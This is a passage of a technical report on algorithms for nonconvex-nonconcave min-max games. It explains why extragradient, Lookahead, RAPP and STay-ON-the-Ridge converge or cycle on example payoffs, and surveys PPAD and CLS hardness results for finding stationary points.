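If an averaged network fails the tests above, one can change the algorithm so that its last iterate converges, or accept a first-order stationary point instead of an equilibrium. Both approaches work on the payoff xy and on some nonconvex-nonconcave payoffs. For general payoffs, even finding an approximate stationary point can take exponentially many gradient evaluations.

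### Why extragradient stops the spiral on xy

Gradient descent-ascent steps against F(z), the vector that holds the gradient in x and minus the gradient in y. Extragradient computes F twice per round, first at the current pair and then at a trial point:

    trial point:  z⁺ = zₜ − η F(zₜ)
    update:       zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η F(z⁺)

The update starts from zₜ, and the trial point only supplies the gradient. For f(x, y) = xy without limits on the strategies, substituting one line into the other gives

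    xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η yₜ − η² xₜ
    yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η xₜ − η² yₜ

These are the updates of gradient descent-ascent plus a pull of size η² towards zero. They are the same as the updates of gradient descent-ascent on xy + (η/2)x² − (η/2)y², so on this game extragradient adds the curvature that xy lacks. The squared distance from the equilibrium changes by a factor of 1 − η² + η⁴ per round, which is below 1 for any step size between 0 and 1. Starting from (1, 0) with η = 0.1, extragradient is 0.61 from the equilibrium after 100 rounds and 0.007 after 1,000. Gradient descent-ascent is 1.64 and about 145 away after the same numbers of rounds.

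The optimistic update needs only one new gradient per round, because it reuses the previous one:

    zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η ( 2F(zₜ) − F(zₜ₋₁) )

Optimistic gradient descent uses the difference F(zₜ) − F(zₜ₋₁) to estimate the next change in the gradient, so it doesn't need extragradient's trial step. On xy with η = 0.1, both methods shrink the distance to the equilibrium by about 0.5% per round.

### Cycles that contain no stationary point

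The pull towards the equilibrium is of order η², while an ordinary step is of order η. On xy nothing competes with the pull, because for very small steps the players move in a perfect circle. In other games, the payoff itself can push the players outwards. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms*, added a small term to xy to show this:

    f(x, y) = xy + ε ( y²/2 − y⁴/4 )

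The gradient is y with respect to x and x + ε(y − y³) with respect to y, and both vanish only at (0, 0). For small ε the players still move in near-circles, but the added term changes their squared distance r² from the origin at a rate of 2ε(y² − y⁴). Over one lap, y² averages r²/2 and y⁴ averages 3r⁴/8, so r² grows when below 4/3 and shrinks when above. From every start except the origin, the players end up circling at a distance of about 1.15. Hsieh and colleagues call such a cycle a spurious attractor because it attracts the players but contains no stationary point.

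Extragradient escapes this cycle only if its steps are large enough. Near the origin, its pull reduces r² by about η²r² per round and the added term increases it by about ηεr², so r shrinks when η is greater than ε. With ε = 0.01, extragradient reaches the origin if η is fixed at 0.1 but circles if η is 0.001. Noisy gradients usually call for steps that shrink towards zero, and these eventually fall below any ε. Hsieh and colleagues prove that, with suitably shrinking steps, a family of methods follows the same continuous motion in the long run and can get trapped by the same attractors. The family includes gradient descent-ascent, extragradient, the optimistic update, and versions in which the players take turns or one player takes several steps per round.

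Reaching the origin would not have solved this game either. With x at 0, player y gains by moving a little in either direction.

Averaging can fail on such cycles even when the stationary point is the only goal. Hsieh and colleagues give a second game,

    f(x, y) = x(y − 0.45) + φ(x) − φ(y),    φ(z) = z²/4 − z⁴/2 + z⁶/6

The game's stationary point near (0.08, 0.4) attracts players who start close to it. A repelling cycle surrounds this point, and an attracting cycle surrounds the repelling one, so players who start outside the repelling cycle never reach the stationary point. Averaging works on xy because the gradients are linear in the strategies and cancel over a full lap. Here φ adds cubic and fifth-power terms to the gradients, so the gradient at the average pair need not be zero. In experiments by Hsieh and colleagues, the running average can converge to a non-stationary point.

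They also tried several methods that use second derivatives, as well as adaptive methods such as Adam, the usual choice for training GANs, and these failed on the two games too. But the games have only one variable per player, and Hsieh and colleagues leave open whether such cycles occur in large-scale training.

### A method that always reaches a stationary point

Daskalakis and colleagues designed STay-ON-the-Ridge to avoid cycles altogether. They compared it with other methods on two payoffs, with both strategies between −1 and 1:

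    f₁(x, y) = ( 4x² − (y − 3x + x³/20)² − y⁴/10 ) · exp( −(x² + y²)/100 )
    f₂(x, y) = −xy − y²/20 + S( (x² + y²)/2 ) · y²/10,    S(s) = 3s² − 2s³

The target in both games is (0, 0). In f₂ the overall coefficient of y² is negative within distance 1 of the origin and positive beyond it, so the game is well behaved only near the target. The comparison includes Follow-the-Ridge, an earlier second-order method that is guaranteed to converge only when it starts near a solution.

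| Method | On f₁ | On f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent-ascent | Cycles from every start except (0, 0) | Slowly reaches (0, 0) from nearby, otherwise runs to the boundary |
| Extragradient and optimistic | The same cycle | Quickly reaches (0, 0), from a somewhat larger region |
| Follow-the-Ridge | Reaches (0, 0) | Reaches (0, 0) very quickly, but from a smaller region |
| STay-ON-the-Ridge, from (−1, −1) | Reaches (0, 0) | Reaches (0, 0) |

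Two small test functions are weak evidence of general performance, but the method also has a proof. The method treats both players' variables as one list and satisfies them one at a time. A variable is satisfied if its slope is zero, or if it is at an end of its interval and the player controlling it would move it further out if allowed. A pair is a first-order stationary point if every variable is satisfied.

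Suppose the strategies lie between 0 and 1 and the payoff is u² + uv − v², with u = x − 1/2 and v = y − 1/2. The method starts in the corner (0, 0), where the player choosing x gains by raising it. It raises x with y fixed until the slope in x is zero, at (3/4, 0). It then raises y while adjusting x to keep that slope at zero. This leads in a straight line to (1/2, 1/2), where the slope in y is also zero. The method needs second derivatives of the payoff to compute how x must change with y.

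In larger games, a variable may hit the end of its interval while the method is adjusting it. The method then goes back to an earlier variable, or holds the blocked one at the boundary, so the number of satisfied variables can fall. Since no quantity improves steadily, the convergence proof uses a graph instead. Its nodes are the points where the method can start a new stage, and an arrow leads from each node to the point where the next stage starts. Under the theorem's assumptions, the graph is finite, each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, and the starting corner has no arrow in. The path from the corner can't revisit a node, because returning to the corner would require an arrow into it, and returning to any other node would require a second arrow into that node. Since the graph is finite, the path must end, and it can end only at a stationary point.

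The guarantee has three weaknesses.

- **Speed.** The proof bounds the running time by the number of small balls that fit into the strategy space without overlapping, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. Daskalakis and colleagues also give a version with discrete steps, but without a rate.
- **Assumptions.** The second derivatives must not degenerate where slopes are zero. Plain xy violates this, because its slope in x does not depend on x.
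- **Quality of the answer.** The method finds a local equilibrium only in the weak sense described earlier, in which a player may still gain up to order δ² by moving δ. At (0, 0) in f₁, player x gains about 5δ².

Each stage also solves a system of linear equations, with one equation for every variable whose slope it holds at zero. For a million weights, the matrix would have up to 10¹² entries.

### Payoffs for which every stationary point is a solution

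Faster guarantees need assumptions about the payoff. One is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, used earlier for player y alone. Under this condition, a player whose slope is zero cannot do better by changing only their own choice. The function x² + 3sin²(x) satisfies the condition although it is not convex, but (x² − 1)² violates it at x = 0, where the slope is zero and the loss is not minimal.

If both players satisfy the condition, gradient descent-ascent with the players taking turns converges to an equilibrium at a linear rate, meaning the error falls by a constant factor per round. Chao and Etesami (2026), in *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games*, credit this result to Yang and colleagues and extend the condition to games with any number of players, including games that are not zero-sum. Every stationary point in these games is still an equilibrium, but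 the linear rate is no longer guaranteed. For example, when two players share the loss (x₁ + x₂)², updating one randomly chosen player at a time converges linearly, but adding the very flat term exp(−1/(x₁ − x₂)²) to the loss makes convergence much slower.

### Payoffs whose gradients roughly point towards a solution

Another kind of assumption concerns directions. The Minty condition requires a pair z\* such that F(z)·(z − z\*) ≥ 0 for every z, so that a small step against F(z) never leads away from z\*. This makes z\* an equilibrium, so the condition fails in every game without one, such as −(x − y)². The weak Minty condition, due to Diakonikolas and colleagues, tolerates some movement in the wrong direction:

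    F(z)·(z − z*)  ≥  −ν ‖F(z)‖²

Here z\* only has to be a stationary point. *Solving Stochastic Variational Inequalities without the Bounded Variance Assumption* (2026) describes this condition as among the weakest known to give convergence rates in nonconvex-nonconcave games. If the same inequality holds for every two pairs z and z′, with F(z) − F(z′) in place of F(z), the problem is comonotone. When ν = 0, comonotonicity reduces to monotonicity, which is equivalent to the payoff being convex-concave.

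An example shows how much curvature of the wrong kind these conditions allow:

    f(x, y) = xy − (a/2) x² + (a/2) y²,    a > 0

This payoff is concave in x and convex in y, the opposite of what the averaging theorem requires. However, F(z)·z = −a‖z‖² and ‖F(z)‖² = (1 + a²)‖z‖², so the game is comonotone with ν = a/(1 + a²). The interaction term xy makes up for the curvature if a is small. With a = 0.1 and η = 0.5, extragradient spirals in to (0, 0). With η = 0.1 it spirals out, because its pull toward the origin is again too weak when steps are small.

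The algorithm converges to a stationary point, but each player can gain aδ²/2 by moving δ away from it. Convergence under a weak Minty condition is therefore not evidence that the limit is an equilibrium.

### Feeding an average back into training

The averages in the previous section never affected training. Lookahead, a method that Chavdarova and colleagues popularised for GANs, restarts training from an average. It runs τ ordinary steps from zₖ to reach a point w, then moves only part of the way there:

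    zₖ₊₁  =  (1 − λ) zₖ  +  λ w

With τ = 1, Lookahead only shortens the step. With more steps, it can cut across the circle in the game xy. If η = 0.1 and λ = 1/2, gradient descent-ascent travels about half a lap in 31 steps. The midpoint between the start and the end is then close to the centre, so one round of Lookahead reduces the distance to the centre from 1 to 0.09. After 63 steps, a full lap, w is back on the starting side but further out, and a round of Lookahead increases the distance from 1 to 1.18.

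In *Stable Nonconvex-Nonconcave Training via Linear Interpolation*, Pethick, Xie and Cevher (2023) proved that Lookahead with two inner steps of gradient descent-ascent converges on some comonotone problems if the interpolation weight λ is below 1/2. They also gave a counterexample showing that it can fail to converge when the number of inner steps, τ, is large. Lookahead converges for any τ if the inner algorithm never moves farther from a solution, even if that algorithm does not converge on its own.

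The paper's own method, RAPP, replaces Lookahead's inner steps. Each new step starts from zₖ but uses the gradient at the latest inner point, w ← zₖ − ηF(w). Repeating this approximates the proximal point method, in which a step uses the gradient at the point where it lands. RAPP then interpolates as Lookahead does, and its last iterate converges.

If L is the smoothness of the payoff, the proofs cover these ranges of ν. The last column translates them into the example above.

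| Method | Largest ν covered | Largest a in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Extragradient, last iterate | 1/(8L) | 0.13 |
| Lookahead, two steps | 1/(3√3·L) | 0.20 |
| RAPP, last iterate | 1/(2L) | 0.58 |

In experiments, both Lookahead and RAPP converged on the second game of Hsieh and colleagues, where extragradient could not reach the stationary point from outside. Pethick and colleagues also found that both methods stabilise GAN training. *Beyond First-Order Methods for ℓₚ-Structured Non-Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2026) tests its methods, which use higher derivatives, on a version of Hsieh and colleagues' second game modified to satisfy a weak Minty condition.

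### Turning the game into a minimisation problem

Dong, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods*, avoid cycles by replacing the two opposing aims with a single function to minimise. They first measure how much player y could gain if moving were costly:

    G(x, y)  =  max over v of [ f(x, v) − (p/2)‖v − y‖² ]  −  f(x, y)

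If p is larger than the smoothness of f, the maximisation is easy, and G is zero exactly where the slope of f in y is zero. The algorithm then runs gradient descent in both x and y on P = f + c·G, with a large constant c. Because P falls in every round, (x, y) cannot cycle.

For −(x − y)² with p = 4 and c = 6, P equals (x − y)². Gradient descent on P from (0.5, 0) goes to (0.25, 0.25), where both slopes are zero, whereas gradient descent-ascent ended at (1, 1). The new pair is not an equilibrium either, since its duality gap is about 1.56 when strategies lie between −1 and 1.

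Dong and colleagues prove that one of the iterates is an ε-stationary point within about ε⁻² gradients, up to logarithms. This matches the rate of gradient descent on an ordinary nonconvex function. The proof assumes that the region where P is small is bounded, and that the slope in y changes in proportion to y's movement near points where that slope is zero. The second condition holds if the curvature in y is nonzero at every such point, and the curvature may have either sign. Player y may therefore end up at the worst reply instead of the best. In one of their examples, y's payoff at the stationary point is 0, although y could get 12.5.

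The condition rules out the game xy, whose slope in y is x for every value of y. Averaging solves that game, so neither approach works for every game the other does.

### How hard it is to find a stationary point

Several recent results explain why all these guarantees need assumptions. Some of them use a complexity class called PPAD, which contains the search problems that reduce to a particular problem on a huge directed graph where every node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. Given one node where a path starts and a way to compute any node's neighbours, the problem is to find another node where a path starts or ends. Such a node always exists, but nobody knows a method that always finds one in polynomial time, and following the path can take exponentially many steps.

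STay-ON-the-Ridge follows a path of this kind. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD, including finding a Nash equilibrium in general two-player games with finitely many actions.

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved the first such result in 2021, for players whose strategies are jointly constrained, so that the allowed values of x depend on y. For example, x and y may have to stay close together. They showed that finding an approximate stationary point is PPAD-hard and requires a number of queries exponential in the dimension d or in 1/ε, where each query returns the payoff or its gradient at one point. Bernasconi and colleagues point out that the bound holds even when the payoff is concave in y, a case that is tractable if the players choose independently. The difficulty therefore came from the joint constraint, and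 the usual setting, in which players choose independently, remained open.

*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026) settled the question for the usual setting, where each player chooses d numbers between 0 and 1 independently of the other. The problem is still PPAD-hard there, even if 1/ε and the bounds on the payoff and its slopes grow only polynomially with d.

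Earlier hardness proofs for games made one player imitate the other. This fails in a zero-sum game, because when one player gains by being close, the other gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead used the distance between the players to encode a bit, with "far apart" for 1 and "close together" for 0. They built a payoff whose stationary points respect the gates of a logical circuit, except possibly when the players are close together where they should be far apart. In that case, the payoff ensures that the players' position solves a different PPAD-hard problem, so any stationary point solves one hard problem or the other.

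This result assumes that some problems in PPAD have no fast algorithm. The exponential query bound that Bernasconi and colleagues proved in May 2026, used above for distributions of play, needs no such assumption, but it covers only algorithms that learn about the payoff through queries. To prove it, they hid an unknown function inside the circuit and showed that an algorithm must query that function exponentially often. The bound holds for independent strategies in [0, 1]ᵈ and for payoffs whose values and gradients change at most as fast as the strategies. It also holds for algorithms that can query second derivatives, or derivatives of any fixed order, so it applies to methods like STay-ON-the-Ridge.

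Both results need many variables. In October 2026, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues studied games with one variable per player in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*. In such games, searching a fine enough grid finds an approximate stationary point, so the question is how the computation required grows with the number of correct digits.

They proved that the problem is CLS-hard. CLS is the part of PPAD whose problems can also be solved by a search that improves some quantity at every step. Finding a stationary point of an ordinary function by gradient descent is one of the hardest problems in CLS. A method whose running time is polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy is therefore unlikely.

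They also proved that any deterministic algorithm needs on the order of 1/√ε queries to find a pair that gradient descent-ascent moves by at most ε. Their payoff contains a hidden winding path on a grid. The only solution is at the end of the path, and the algorithm has to trace the path to find it. If ε instead limits the first-order gain, as in this report's definition of a stationary point, the bound for payoffs of fixed smoothness is weaker, on the order of ε^(−1/3).

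| Result | Strategies | What is hard | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2021 | Jointly constrained | PPAD-hard, and exponentially many queries in d or 1/ε | PPAD has no fast algorithms, for the first part only |
| Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026 | Independent, in [0, 1]ᵈ | PPAD-hard for ε polynomially small in d | PPAD has no fast algorithms |
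| Bernasconi and colleagues, May 2026 | Independent, in [0, 1]ᵈ | Exponentially many queries in d, for ε polynomially small in d | None |
| Kalavasis and colleagues, October 2026 | One variable per player | CLS-hard, and order 1/√ε queries for deterministic algorithms | CLS has no fast algorithms, for the first part only |

Kalavasis and colleagues also cite two 2026 papers that prove PPAD-hardness for quadratic payoffs. The gradients of such payoffs are linear, which is why the average over a cycle was stationary on xy. That argument leaves out projection, which changes how the players move at the boundary of the strategy set.

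### What this means for averaging

The query bound applies to every way of processing the output of a gradient method. Suppose someone runs gradient descent-ascent, extragradient or another gradient method for T rounds, then applies a fixed rule to the iterates and gradients. The rule could return the mean, an exponential average, the last iterate or the iterate with the smallest slopes. Together, the run and the rule are one algorithm that makes about T queries, plus any the rule makes.

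If T grows only polynomially with d, this algorithm fails on some smooth payoff. So no such rule can always produce an approximate stationary point from polynomially many rounds, at accuracies that shrink polynomially with d. This conclusion does not apply to the Φ-equilibria that online gradient descent reaches efficiently, because they are distributions over pairs.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

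The theorems show that for every algorithm there is a bad payoff, but these payoffs are elaborate constructions. No result shows that the payoffs of GANs or adversarial training contain anything similar. Global minimisation is also intractable in the worst case, but it often succeeds in practice when training a single network.

The constructions are also very large. With the constants in the proof by Bernasconi and colleagues, each player has more than 10⁶⁰ variables, and the exponent in the number of queries grows only like the 36th root of d. A tighter proof might improve these numbers, but the current bound gives no query count for a network with a billion weights.

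Bernasconi and colleagues leave open whether, for any fixed accuracy ε, a number of queries polynomial in the dimension d is enough, for example on the order of d^(1/ε). An algorithm with that guarantee would be slow for small ε, but its query count would not grow exponentially with d.

Finally, these results concern finding a stationary point. Checking whether a pair of networks is close to one is easy, because it only requires computing each player's gradient on a large batch of data and seeing whether both gradients are close to zero. Unlike estimating the duality gap, this takes no search, so it can be used to test the last iterate, an average or the output of Lookahead. A pair that passes may still be far from an equilibrium, but a pair with large gradients is not an equilibrium.
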